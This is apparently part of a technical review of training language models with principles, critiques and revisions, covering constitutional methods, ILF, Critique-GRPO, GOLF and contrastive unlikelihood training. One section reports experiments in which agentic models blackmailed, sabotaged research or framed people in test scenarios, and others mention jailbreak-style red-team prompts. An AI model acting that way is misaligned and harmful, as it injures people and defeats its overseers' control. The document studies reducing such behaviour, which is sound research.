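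Bell and colleagues conclude that a constitution is more than the sum of its parts. Someone reading one principle at a time can hardly notice that the list omits safety, so the two results are compatible. But the comparison doesn't show that written reasons made the new constitution better, because the new one also drew on PRISM and the older one did not. All 70 survey comments that mentioned safety, ethics or fairness favoured the new constitution, and these themes are much more common in PRISM than in HelpSteer2. Fairness, for example, came up in 11.5 percent of PRISM records and 0.7 percent of HelpSteer2 records. Much of the preference probably came from the values added from PRISM. A fairer test of the reasons would build both constitutions from HelpSteer2 alone.

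The researchers also trained two versions of Mistral 7B, one on each constitution, using critique, revision and DPO on AI preferences. They gave each model 100 red-team prompts and coded the answers themselves to avoid exposing crowdworkers to toxic material. Harmful or violent suggestions appeared in 11 percent of answers from the model trained on the new constitution and 37 percent from the other. The two models scored nearly the same on standard benchmarks of general knowledge and social bias. Both constitutions had the same number of principles, so the large difference in harmful answers came from the principles' content.

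### Principles from the penal code

Another approach borrows rules that a society has already agreed on. *Statutory AI* (Delage, Canu and colleagues, 2026) used articles of the French penal code as principles. It also replaced the random draw of principles, which can pair an answer with an irrelevant one. In one case, a model looked for misogyny in advice on stealing an iPhone.

Their method first sorts each prompt into one or more of five themes: discrimination, disclosure of confidential information, violence, fraud, and abuse of vulnerable people. The researchers chose the articles for each theme by hand. For confidential information, the model receives Article 226-13, which punishes people who disclose secrets entrusted to them through their work. The model answers the prompt, critiques its answer by checking whether it could lead to a breach of the articles, and revises it once. The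 comparison method uses four rounds of critique and revision with Bai and colleagues' principles.

The test used three models and 1,000 prompts written to get past safety training. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did the sorting, and its labels agreed well with human labels on a sample of 278 prompts. OpenAI's GPT-5 was the main judge of whether answers were harmful. The table shows its judgments and the average time per prompt.

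| Model | Harmful at first | After Constitutional AI | After Statutory AI | Seconds, Constitutional / Statutory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.3% | 14.5% | 3.6% | 101 / 44 |
| Mistral 7B | 80.6% | 29.5% | 21.8% | 71 / 32 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 57.3% | 14.9% | 5.0% | 151 / 48 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash, the second judge, found more harm than GPT-5 at every stage but ranked the methods in the same order. GPT-5's matching ranking matters because Gemini was also one of the models being tested. A chart in the paper shows the two methods as successive stages, but in the written procedure both revise the same original answer.

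The results apply to critique and revision done while a model is answering. Delage and colleagues did no fine-tuning, so they did not test whether a model would learn more from the legally guided revisions. Most of the time saved comes from doing one round instead of four.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the law. The statutory revision request was longer and stricter than the originals. It forbade encouraging harm "even in a fictional or creative context", and harmful requests are often framed as fiction. Sorting the prompts also gave the model information about what kind of harm to look for. The researchers report preliminary signs that full legal articles work better than theme labels alone, especially for weaker models, but they leave the question open. Giving both methods the same revision request, and giving one the labels without the articles, would help separate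 these effects.

Penal law has gaps as a constitution. The test excluded prompts outside the five themes, including some about false historical events and sexually explicit content. An answer can also be cruel or misleading without being a crime, and laws differ between countries. The researchers see legal and broad principles as complementary, with the broad ones covering harms that the law doesn't define. They also found that citing the law could make answers sound cold, so they added an instruction to be empathetic.

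### Explaining the reasons for a principle

The 2022 principles were commands without explanations. Anthropic used a list of standalone principles for Claude, its family of AI models, until January 2026, when it published a much longer constitution that explains the behaviour it wants. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) argues that clear rules are predictable, make violations easier to spot and are harder to manipulate. But they can fail in cases their writers did not foresee, and a model may draw the wrong lesson from them. For example, a model that learned always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this did not serve the person, might come to put protecting itself above meeting people's needs. Anthropic therefore keeps fixed rules for a few high-stakes matters, such as help with biological weapons, and otherwise relies mainly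 on explained values and the model's judgement.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments at Anthropic that are relevant to this argument. In fictional scenarios, a model working as an agent could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 percent of cases on average. Fine-tuning it on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant resisted similar temptations reduced this only to 15 percent.

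The researchers then generated new transcripts with a temporary instruction to think carefully about ethics and act openly within established rules. They removed the instruction before training and again kept only transcripts in which the assistant behaved well. This time the rate fell to about 3 percent. The assistant resisted the temptation in both sets of transcripts, so the main difference was that it discussed its values more in the second. That supports teaching reasons as well as actions, although the instruction may have improved the responses in other ways.

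They got a similar result from conversations in which a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma, even though these looked quite different from the test. Training on only 3 million tokens of such advice brought the rate to about 1 percent, matching the result from a set of temptation transcripts 28 times larger. It also gave better results on a broader assessment of misaligned behaviour, so the model had learned more than how to pass one kind of test.

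The process that produced the advice data is the closest recent counterpart to the critique-and-revision cycle. Claude wrote a first answer with a relevant section of the constitution in its instructions. A new instance of Claude then reviewed the conversation against that section and rewrote the answer to follow it more closely. When the researchers skipped the rewrite, the trained model misbehaved in 19 percent of cases, barely better than before training. Claude already had the section when it wrote the first answer, so most of the benefit seems to come from the rewrite.

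This result is compatible with the 2022 finding by Bai and colleagues that critiques made little difference in large models. They compared revisions made with and without a written critique, whereas Kutasov and colleagues compared training on revised and unrevised answers. A revision can matter a great deal even if the model doesn't first write down what is wrong.

Kutasov and colleagues also taught the constitution without critiquing or revising answers to users. They trained models on synthetic documents discussing it and fictional stories about well-behaved AIs, and the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent. Documents taught the constitution's content better than the same material rewritten as questions and answers. The researchers caution that such methods do not replace good reinforcement learning, and that their tests cover a limited set of situations.

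### What developers disclose about current training

Anthropic says Claude uses the constitution to help produce training material that teaches the document's content, conversations where it might be relevant, responses that follow it, and rankings of possible responses. The rankings resemble the comparisons in the second stage of Constitutional AI. Anthropic traces these uses to the Constitutional AI techniques it adopted for Claude in 2023 but says its approach has changed significantly since then. It does not mention critique and revision in its announcement.

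Kutasov and colleagues describe a single step of review and rewriting, guided by the constitution, with no separate critique. They say their experimental findings underlie most of the changes to safety training data between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic has not disclosed how much of Claude's training data goes through such a step, or how many times.

Anthropic wrote its constitution primarily for Claude, while OpenAI publishes its equivalent, the Model Spec, mainly for people to read. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Spec "an interface, not an implementation". OpenAI leaves out the exact training recipe because it may change while the intended behaviour stays the same. OpenAI also defends giving capable models explicit rules, arguing that greater intelligence does not settle disagreements about values and that people would have nothing specific to debate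 if the only instruction were to be helpful and safe.

One technique OpenAI does name is deliberative alignment, introduced in 2024. A model learns the text of safety rules and how to reason about the relevant ones before it answers. The rules shape the first answer, whereas in Constitutional AI's supervised stage the model applies rules to an answer it has already written. In its March 2026 account, OpenAI says such techniques help but are not a complete solution, because a model can give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently in new situations.

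In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement where instructions don't cover a situation. This brings its reasoning closer to Anthropic's, though Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He also objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model or a reader what to do in hard cases.

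According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Reuters report, OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the revised Spec. The company is exploring new training methods to help models internalise the principles, but it is unclear from these accounts whether the methods include critique and revision.

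## Training on revisions made from outside feedback

Imitation learning from language feedback (ILF) trains a model on revisions of its answers, as the supervised stage of Constitutional AI does, but in ILF people write the critiques. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues introduced ILF in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), eight months before Constitutional AI.

### How ILF works

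One round has four steps:

1. The model answers a prompt x with y, and a person writes a critique j.
2. A refiner, which is a model able to follow critiques, reads x, y and j and writes several revisions.
3. A scoring function selects the revision ŷ* that makes the best use of the critique.
4. Fine-tuning makes the original model more likely to give ŷ* in response to x alone.

The loss is that of ordinary supervised fine-tuning, averaged over prompts:

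$$L_{\text{ILF}} = -\mathbb{E}_{x}\, \log p_\theta(\hat{y}^* \mid x).$$

The training example leaves out the first answer and the critique, so the model learns to give the revised answer without a critique in its input. Developers can then collect critiques of the new model's answers and repeat the process.

The scoring function depends on the task. For code, it checks whether the revision passes unit tests. For summaries, the score is the probability that a language model answers "Yes" when asked whether the revision incorporates the feedback.

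### The case for imitating the best revision

Two later papers derive this loss from a more ambitious goal: Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, and Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Natural Language Feedback*. Suppose a reward R measured the quality of any answer. The ideal model would follow the target distribution

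$$p^*(\hat{y} \mid x) \propto \exp\big(\beta R(\hat{y}, x)\big),$$

where better answers are more likely and a larger β favours the best ones more strongly. Training should then minimise the KL divergence from this target to the model. The target does not depend on the model's weights, so this is equivalent to minimising

$$-\sum_{\hat{y}} p^*(\hat{y} \mid x) \log p_\theta(\hat{y} \mid x),$$

which is the supervised loss on answers drawn from the target.

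Nobody can draw answers from the target directly. The derivation therefore uses importance sampling, which draws them from another distribution q and gives each one a weight of p*/q. Here q describes the whole process of answering, critiquing and revising:

$$q(\hat{y} \mid x) = \sum_{y,\,j} p_{\text{refiner}}(\hat{y} \mid x, y, j)\; p(j \mid x, y)\; p_\theta(y \mid x).$$

The critique brings q closer to the target, so that a handful of samples is likely to include a good answer.

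The weighted sum reduces to ILF's loss under two assumptions. The first is that q is roughly constant across the sampled revisions, so the weights depend only on the reward. The researchers justify this assumption by the high quality of human feedback. The second is that β grows without limit, so only the revision with the highest reward counts. For example, if three revisions have rewards of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, their weights are 0.39, 0.35 and 0.26 when β is 1, but the first revision's weight rises to 0.993 when β is 50.

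A constant q is implausible, since any model produces some phrasings more often than others, but this matters little because differences in reward outweigh any fixed differences in q as β grows. Letting β grow without limit is harder to defend, because the target then puts all its probability on the highest-reward answers. That conflicts with the researchers' claim that ILF teaches a diverse range of good answers, whereas reinforcement learning looks for whatever maximises reward. In practice, ILF keeps some variety because it selects the best of a few revisions, which is seldom the best possible answer.

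The argument also requires a capable refiner and a score that tracks quality. In the summarization work, the score measures how well a revision follows the critique, so if the critique is mistaken, the method selects the revision that best follows the mistake.

### Summaries from GPT-3

In 2022, few models could act as the refiner, the model that revises an output using feedback. Scheurer and colleagues asked versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 to remove particular offensive words from a sentence. The largest version, with 175 billion parameters, produced exactly the right sentence 38.5 percent of the time. A version with about 6.7 billion parameters did so 8.7 percent of the time, and the smaller ones about 1 percent.

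The researchers then had InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, write 100 summaries of Reddit posts. They critiqued each summary, and InstructGPT produced 20 revisions of it. For each summary, they chose the revision closest in meaning to the critique, as measured by embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning), and fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on these revisions. Raters preferred the fine-tuned model's summaries to those written by the Reddit users 51 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent for InstructGPT's.

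OpenAI did not allow outsiders to fine-tune InstructGPT, so plain GPT-3 was trained on a better model's writing. The fairer baseline is therefore GPT-3 fine-tuned on InstructGPT's first drafts, which scored 44 percent. The model trained on revisions beat this baseline 57 percent of the time, with a standard error of 5 points, an encouraging but not conclusive result.

In the much larger 2023 study, Scheurer and colleagues paid annotators to critique 5,000 summaries by naming the most important shortcoming of each. These critiques were more varied than the researchers' own, and selecting revisions by embeddings now did no better than chance. Revisions selected by a language model beat randomly chosen ones 56 percent of the time. The longest revisions beat them 65 percent of the time, so raters may have been rewarding length or coverage as much as attention to the critique.

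Annotators also wrote new reference summaries, which raters preferred to the Reddit users' own 72 percent of the time. Against these new summaries, the model trained on revisions won 31.3 percent of comparisons, compared with 28.9 percent for the model trained on the human summaries, 27.3 percent for the model trained on first drafts, and 22.5 percent for the instruction-tuned model that wrote the drafts. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the lead over training on human summaries is about one standard error of the difference. A cautious reading is that the revisions were about as useful for training as the human summaries, even though the human summaries were better texts. This may be because the model could fit the revisions more closely.

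With only 100 critiques, ILF did worse than the instruction-tuned model, the opposite of the 2022 result. The researchers suspect this is because their own critiques had more often spelled out what the revision should contain.

The paper's claim of human-level summaries depends on comparisons as well as critiques. The researchers trained a reward model on annotators' choices between pairs of summaries and used it to pick the best of 64 summaries for each post. When the summaries came from the instruction-tuned model, this method beat every fine-tuned model, even though it used no critiques. It also raised the ILF model's win rate to 50.8 percent, but this required generating 64 summaries for every one used.

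To find out what the critiques contributed, the researchers had raters compare revisions with first drafts. Revisions written without a critique won 59.4 percent of the time and those written with one won 63.9 percent, so most of the improvement came from simply asking for a better summary. Selecting the best of five critique-based revisions raised the win rate to 69.1 percent. Critiques had a clearer effect on the faults they named. Revisions fixed the main fault 31 percent of the time without the critique, 50 percent with it and 57 percent after selection. The researchers did not train a model on revisions made without critiques, so the critiques' contribution to the final win rate is unknown.

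### Programs from CodeGen

Code gives a cleaner test because a program can check the result. Chen and colleagues used CodeGen-Mono, an open model with 6.1 billion parameters, and MBPP, a set of 974 beginner-level Python tasks with unit tests. They collected critiques only for tasks on which the model had failed all 30 attempts. Annotators chose a faulty program, described the fault and how to fix it, and then repaired the code with as few edits as possible. This took 27 minutes and cost $23 per program on average. The researchers expect writing a critique is often less work than repairing the code, but they did not time the two separately.

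The researchers trained a copy of CodeGen on 44 of these repairs to serve as the refiner. They then gave it people's critiques of programs for another 128 tasks, and it wrote at least one passing revision for 78 of them. They trained the final model on only those 78 programs. Their reported total of 122 critiques excludes the 50 that produced no passing revision.

The table shows how often the final model solved 100 test tasks, in one try and within ten.

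| Training data | One try | Ten tries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 59% |
| MBPP's own solutions | 22% | 63% |
| Human repairs | 33% | 68% |
| Revisions from human critiques (ILF) | 36% | 68% |
| InstructGPT's revisions from its own critiques | 25% | 59% |

The rise from 22 to 36 percent highlighted in the abstract is measured against a model that training had made less accurate on the first try. The gain over the untrained model is 10 points. The 3-point gap between ILF and human repairs is too small to mean much on 100 tasks. MBPP's own solutions may have helped less because CodeGen assigned low probability to more of them, whereas a revision stays close to what the model would have written.

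Before any refiner training, CodeGen repaired 13.8 percent of the programs within ten tries when given the right critique, and 4.0 percent when given a critique of a different program. This difference is the best evidence that the model used the content of the critiques.

The comparison with InstructGPT is harder to interpret, since InstructGPT wrote both the critiques and the revisions. *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback* (Chen, Scheurer and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, examined 50 critiques written by people and 50 by InstructGPT. The human critiques addressed 1.8 bugs on average and InstructGPT's addressed 1.1. InstructGPT reported nothing to fix in 14 percent of its critiques, although every program had failed its tests. Its revisions were often correct even when its critiques were not, much as Bai and colleagues found with Constitutional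 AI. The more bugs a critique covered, the less often the refiner's revision passed the tests. Chen and colleagues suggest splitting critiques that cover several bugs into steps.

### What the revision leaves out

In the Python example, ILF would give the refiner the answer `list(range(1, n + 1))` and the critique "Don't include n." It would then select `list(range(1, n))` and fine-tune the model on the prompt and that code. This training data contains a good answer but no indication that the model's own answer was wrong or that the fault was `+ 1`.

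Training on the revision still teaches the model some of the correction. The probabilities of the possible tokens after `n` must add up to 1, so making the closing bracket more likely makes `+ 1` less likely. But if the refiner had written a loop instead, training would mainly have taught the model to write loops, and would have done little to stop it writing `n + 1` when it did use `range`.

Xu and colleagues, who use ILF as a baseline for CUT, similarly argue that ILF uses critiques too indirectly to correct the weaknesses they describe, and that it assumes a critique can always elicit a better answer.

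A variant credited to Yu and colleagues (2023) also trains on the original answer, using DPO with the revision as the preferred answer and the original as the rejected one. Three of the small-model studies of Constitutional AI did the same.

A preference pair can locate the fault quite precisely when the edit is small. DPO compares the two answers' log-probabilities, which are sums over their tokens. The two programs are identical up to `n`, so the terms for that part cancel, and the loss depends only on what comes next, which is `+ 1))` in one program and `))` in the other. If the refiner also renames a variable and adds a comment, the loss covers those changes too and doesn't distinguish the ones that mattered. Minimal edits of the kind Chen and colleagues asked for would therefore make better preference pairs than complete rewrites.

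### Revisions inside reinforcement learning

In 2025, researchers began adding revisions to online reinforcement learning, in which a model also learns from its own failures during training. *Critique-GRPO* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) addresses problems that GRPO cannot learn from because every attempt fails. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained with GRPO still failed 29 percent of its training problems on all four attempts. Given a model-written, step-by-step critique, it could correct its answers to 55 percent of these problems. When told only that its answer was wrong, it corrected 7 percent, and adding the correct final answer did not help.

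The researchers give a theoretical reason for the difference. Suppose a solution has L steps with S options at each. A learner told only whether the whole solution is right may have to try on the order of S^L sequences. If a critique locates the first wrong step, the learner can fix one step at a time, which takes about S × L tries. With 10 steps and 5 options, that is 50 tries instead of nearly 10 million. The argument assumes that the critic locates the error correctly, but in the test above, only 60 percent of the step-by-step critiques counted as valid.

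Critique-GRPO starts by sampling n answers to a problem and collecting a reward and a critique for each. If all n are wrong, the model revises them using the critiques. The method adds k of the revisions to the group, choosing correct ones first, and computes every advantage against the average of the enlarged group:

$$A_i = R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_{n+k}).$$

If four answers fail and the method adds one correct revision, the average reward is 0.2. The revision gets an advantage of 0.8 and each failure gets −0.2, so the model can learn from a group that would otherwise have provided no training signal.

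Leaving out the clipping that limits the size of each update, training maximises

$$J = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_t \frac{p_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})}{p_{\text{old}}(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})}\, A_i \;+\; \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sum_t \frac{p_\theta(\hat{y}_{i,t} \mid x, \hat{y}_{i,<t})}{p_\theta(\hat{y}_{i,t} \mid x, \hat{y}_{i,<t}) + \gamma}\, \hat{A}_i,$$

where $p_{\text{old}}$ is the model that sampled the answers, $\hat{A}_i$ is a revision's advantage and γ is a constant between 0 and 1. As in ILF, the probability of a revision depends on the prompt alone, without the critique. The fraction in the second term, which the researchers call policy shaping, gives the strongest push to tokens the model finds unlikely. With γ = 0.1, raising a token's probability from 0.01 to 0.11 raises the fraction from 0.09 to 0.52. Raising it from 0.80 to 0.90 adds only 0.01.

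The researchers trained on 4,000 mathematics problems and tested on eight benchmarks of mathematics, science and general reasoning. The table gives average accuracy. Dr. GRPO is GRPO without two of its normalising terms.

| Training method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% | 53.2% |
| Fine-tuning on revisions, as in ILF | 35.2% | 59.5% |
| GRPO | 41.2% | 63.8% |
| Dr. GRPO | 42.7% | 64.5% |
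| Critique-GRPO, told only right or wrong | 44.6% | 66.0% |
| Critique-GRPO, also given the correct answer | 45.3% | 66.3% |
| Critique-GRPO, full critiques | 47.1% | 68.3% |

The abstract reports gains of 15 to 21.6 points for Qwen models over models with no extra training. The gains over Dr. GRPO are smaller, at 4.4 points for the first model and 3.8 for the second. Somewhat more than half of that improvement disappears when a bare verdict replaces the full critique. This is the closest the study comes to isolating what the critique's text adds beyond the verdict, but the runs also differed in how rewards were set. In the runs with full critiques, the critic's verdict determined the reward, while the other runs checked answers against the known solution.

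Zhang and colleagues also made the method's changes to GRPO one at a time on the smaller model. Removing the KL penalty gained 1.5 points. Adding one random critique-guided revision gained 0.6, choosing correct revisions 0.7, and policy shaping 3.1. A correct revision helps little if training barely moves the model towards it, which would explain why the critiques did so little before policy shaping was added. The order of the changes also matters, because policy shaping acts on the revisions and needs them to be there first.

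Smaller critics worked about as well as GPT-4o, which wrote the critiques for the main results. DeepCritic, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to critique mathematics, gave a slightly higher average, 48.0 against 47.1 percent. When Qwen3-8B critiqued its own answers, it reached 68.1 percent, almost the same as with GPT-4o. Learning from revisions during reinforcement learning worked better than learning from them afterward. Running GRPO first and then fine-tuning on revisions of the remaining failures brought Qwen2.5-7B to only 43.2 percent.

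### Combining several failed attempts

Critique-GRPO revises each failed attempt separately, although one may contain a step that another lacks. Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) introduce GOLF (group-level language feedback) in *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*. GOLF puts all the failed attempts at a prompt and their critiques into a single request for revision.

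For each prompt, the model samples N answers and then N revisions based on the combined failures. If the average reward of the first answers is below 1/N and there is a correct revision, it replaces a failed answer in the group. With right-or-wrong rewards, the average is below 1/N only when every answer has failed.

The update adds up two kinds of term and divides by the total number of tokens Z:

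$$J = \frac{1}{Z}\left[\sum_{\text{answers}}\sum_t r_t A + \sum_{\text{revisions}}\sum_t \frac{u_t}{u_t + 0.1}\, A\right], \qquad u_t = \frac{p_\theta(\hat{y}_t \mid x, \hat{y}_{<t})}{p_{\text{old}}(\hat{y}_t \mid x, F, \hat{y}_{<t})}.$$

Here $r_t$ is GRPO's probability ratio, again without the clipping, and F is the set of failures and critiques. The ratio $u_t$ is small for a token that the model would write only after reading F. As in Critique-GRPO, the fraction rises fastest where $u_t$ is small, so training concentrates on the tokens that the feedback changed. The model is also rewarded for producing the revisions while F is in its context, so it gets better at revising as training continues.

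In mathematics, Qwen3-8B averaged 60.3 percent on three competition benchmarks when trained with GOLF, compared with 57.2 percent with GRPO and 57.0 percent with Critique-GRPO. Critique-GRPO's advantage over GRPO therefore disappeared when other researchers ran it. They used weaker feedback, which gave the correct answer but no step-by-step critique, and they turned off the model's extended reasoning. Either change could account for the lost advantage. In coding, GOLF reached 47.7 percent, 3.6 points above GRPO and about level with the self-distillation method of Hübotter and colleagues.

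On open-ended tasks such as chat and creative writing, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model supplied the rewards and critiques, and GPT-4o judged the results. GOLF averaged 69.3 with Qwen3-8B, compared with 67.1 for the best alternative. With Llama 3.1 8B it averaged 50.2, compared with 40.9 for Critique-GRPO, but that 9.3-point lead falls to 5.9 without one score, a length-adjusted win rate of 69.7 percent on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions. That win rate is 61 percent higher than the figure for GRPO with the same judge. Elsewhere the paper puts the gain on AlpacaEval at 12.7 percent, so the table may contain an error.

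Huang and colleagues tested each source of feedback by removing it. Without critiques, average performance fell by 18.9 percent on open-ended tasks, 4.9 percent in mathematics and 3.6 percent in instruction following. Without the other failed attempts, it fell by 12.2, 6.6 and 2.0 percent. Critiques mattered most on open-ended tasks, where they were prose comments. In mathematics, where they contained little more than the correct answer, seeing several failed attempts helped more.

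Adding a revision only when the first answers had scored badly gave results 27 percent better than adding one every time. Reinforcement learning on the revisions also beat supervised fine-tuning on the same texts, by an average of 37 percent on the open-ended tasks.

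## How contrastive unlikelihood training finds and penalises faulty words

Contrastive unlikelihood training (CUT) uses a critique to find the faulty words in an answer, then makes those words less likely and trains the model to imitate the rest. The model therefore learns which words were wrong, which it can't learn from revisions alone, and nobody has to write a revision. Xu and colleagues introduced CUT in December 2023 and changed the penalty in a 2024 revision of the paper.

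### Unlikelihood training

The penalty comes from earlier work on repetitive text. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, studied a language model that always chose its most probable next token. On average, 43 percent of the short word sequences in its output were repeats, compared with 0.5 percent in human text. Ordinary training raises the probability of the right token but never singles out a wrong one. Their method adds a loss for a set C of unwanted tokens at each position:

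$$L_{\text{UL}} = -\sum_{c \in C} \log\big(1 - p_\theta(c \mid y_{<t})\big).$$

An unwanted token with a probability of 0.9 adds 2.3 to the loss, and one with a probability of 0.1 adds only 0.1. In one version, C contained every word that had already appeared in the text, except the correct next word. In another, the model wrote its own continuation and the loss penalised any repeated phrases. Fewer than 1,500 updates of this second kind reduced repetition substantially.

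A short program can find repeated words, but it can't identify which tokens a comment such as "Don't include n" refers to. The main contribution of contrastive unlikelihood training (CUT) is a way to identify those tokens.

The loss also affects the tokens it does not penalise. A model computes its probabilities from scores called logits, one for each possible token. If the unwanted token has probability p, one step of training lowers its logit in proportion to p. It raises the logit of every other token i in proportion to

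$$\frac{p\,p_i}{1-p}.$$

The largest increase in probability therefore goes to whichever alternative the model already favoured, whether or not it is correct. *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration* (2022) makes the related criticism that penalising single tokens can make irrelevant ones more likely. Welleck and colleagues' first version limited this problem by also training on the correct next word at the same position. CUT cannot do this because it has no correct word for the positions it penalises.

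### One answer with two comments

Xu and colleagues illustrate their data with a word problem. James buys 5 packs of beef that weigh 4 pounds each, at $5.50 a pound. A good answer gives a total weight of 20 pounds and a price of $110. A flawed answer multiplies 5 by 5.50 and gives $27.50. Contrastive unlikelihood training (CUT) combines such answers with comments to make three types of data.

| Type | Answer | Comment | Does the answer fit the question? | Does it fit the question and comment together? |
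|---|---|---|---|---|
| Align-P | $110 | Praise | Yes | Yes |
| Align-N | $27.50 | True critique: it forgets to multiply by the total weight | No | Yes |
| Misalign | $27.50 | False praise: "Your response to the instruction is satisfactory." | No | No |

Align-N has a "Yes" in the last column even though its answer is wrong, because CUT asks the model to "generate a response that intentionally fulfills the judgment", which means writing an answer that deserves the critique. The answer leaves out the multiplication, so it does deserve the critique.

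The faulty words should therefore be more likely when the input contains the true critique. False praise describes a satisfactory answer, so the same words should be less likely when it replaces the critique. Words unrelated to the fault should have about the same probability in both cases. In one of the researchers' examples, an answer contains a small capitalisation error at the word "a". The model gave that word a much higher probability with the true critique than with false praise.

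CUT needs the model to read a critique as a description of the answer, though critiques are usually read as instructions. A model that obeyed the instruction "Don't include n" would make `+ 1` less likely, which would reverse the comparison. A description such as "The answer wrongly includes n" therefore fits CUT better. Part of CUT's training teaches the model the intended reading, but the comparison also has to work early in training.

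### The detection rule

Let $j^-$ be the true critique and $j^+$ the false praise. CUT flags the positions

$$U = \big\{\, t : p_\theta(y_t \mid x, j^-, y_{<t}) > \lambda\, p_\theta(y_t \mid x, j^+, y_{<t}) \,\big\}.$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position t of the flawed answer, $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before it, and λ is a threshold of at least 1. When λ is 1.1, the rule flags a token if its probability is more than 10 percent higher given the true critique than given false praise. With a higher λ, the rule flags fewer correct tokens but misses more faulty ones.

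The model being trained computes both probabilities by processing the same answer twice, once after each comment. Detection takes little compute because the model generates no new text, but it depends on how well the model can interpret the critique. If the critique is too technical for the model, the two probabilities will be nearly equal and the rule will flag no words.

Comparing with false praise probably gives a clearer signal than comparing with no comment. Both inputs then contain a comment, so the mere presence of one has less effect on the result. Praise may also lower the probability of the faulty word, which widens the gap. Later methods also compare a token's probability with and without feedback. For instance, *Using Experience Twice* (2026) gives more credit to tokens that become more likely when the model has read a scoring guide. CUT penalises tokens that become more likely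 with its critique, because the critique describes a fault while the guide supports good work.

The rule depends on the ratio between the two probabilities, so a small absolute increase is enough to flag a rare word. At λ = 1.1, the rule flags an unusual but harmless word that rises from 0.010 to 0.012, while a common word at 0.80 has to rise above 0.88.

### The two losses

The first loss applies to flawed answers. In the 2024 version, for an answer with N tokens, it is

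$$L_1 = -\frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_{t \notin U} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) + \sum_{t \in U} \alpha\, p_\theta(y_t \mid x, j^-, y_{<t})^{\gamma} \log\big(1 - p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\right].$$

The first sum is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the tokens that the rule did not flag. The second is the unlikelihood penalty on the flagged tokens. Both train the model's predictions given only the prompt x, since users won't supply a critique. The constant α sets the overall strength of the penalty, and the exponent γ controls how much the penalty depends on the token's probability under the true critique. The original version did not weight the penalty by this probability, which is the same as setting γ to 0.

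With a positive γ, the penalty is largest for tokens to which the model assigns high probability given the critique. The rare word above would have a weight of only 0.012 when α and γ are both 1. The false flag still does harm, because it removes the word from the first sum and the model no longer learns to imitate it.

The second loss covers good answers as well:

$$L_2 = -\frac{\mathbb{1}(x \to y)}{N}\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \;-\; \frac{1-\mathbb{1}(x \to y)}{N}\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, j, y_{<t}).$$

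The indicator $\mathbb{1}(x \to y)$ is 1 when the answer y satisfies the prompt and 0 otherwise. The model therefore learns to give good answers from the prompt alone, and flawed answers when their critique j is also in the input. CUT minimises $L_1 + L_2$.

CUT trains the model to write a flawed answer when given a critique, so that the model ties the flaw to the critique and behaves differently without one. This also gives the model practice at reading critiques, which the detection rule depends on. An earlier approach, Hindsight, trains on both good and bad answers with a comment in the input. Xu and colleagues object that imitating unsatisfactory answers raises the risk of producing them. The second half of $L_2$ carries the same risk, although CUT offsets it with the penalty in $L_1$ and with good answers that have no comment attached.

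In the online experiments, GPT-4 critiqued the model's own answers, and the model then trained on those critiques. The researchers counted an answer as good if its critique began with "Perfect." and as flawed otherwise. If GPT-4 mistakenly begins its critique of a bad answer with "Perfect.", the model learns to imitate every word of that answer.

In their published example training scripts, Xu and colleagues set λ to 1.1 and α to 1 for online training, and λ to 1.2 and α to 0.5 for Shepherd, an existing collection of critiques. The Shepherd settings flag fewer tokens and penalise them half as strongly, which is sensible when the model did not write the answers.

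### The penalty in the Python example

Suppose the flawed answer is `list(range(1, n + 1))`, the critique is "Don't include n," and the model interprets the critique as a description of the answer it should write. The example treats `+ 1` as a single token, and the probabilities below are invented.

With the true critique in the input, `+ 1` has a probability of 0.6, compared with 0.2 with false praise. At λ = 1.1, the threshold is 1.1 × 0.2 = 0.22, so the rule flags `+ 1`. A neutral token such as `range` might have probabilities of 0.80 and 0.78. Its threshold is 1.1 × 0.78 = 0.858, so the rule does not flag it.

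Now suppose that `+ 1` has a probability of 0.4 when the model sees only the prompt. With α = γ = 1, its penalty before dividing by N is

$$0.6 \times \big(-\log(1 - 0.4)\big) = 0.6 \times 0.51 \approx 0.31.$$

If training lowers that probability to 0.1 and nothing else changes, the penalty falls to 0.06. The method treats `list`, `range` and the brackets as examples to imitate.

The penalty lowers the probability of the faulty token after `n` without specifying that a closing bracket should replace it. The leading alternative gains the most probability, so the model will probably write the right code if that alternative is the bracket, but not if it is `+ 2`. CUT therefore works best when the model's second choice is correct.

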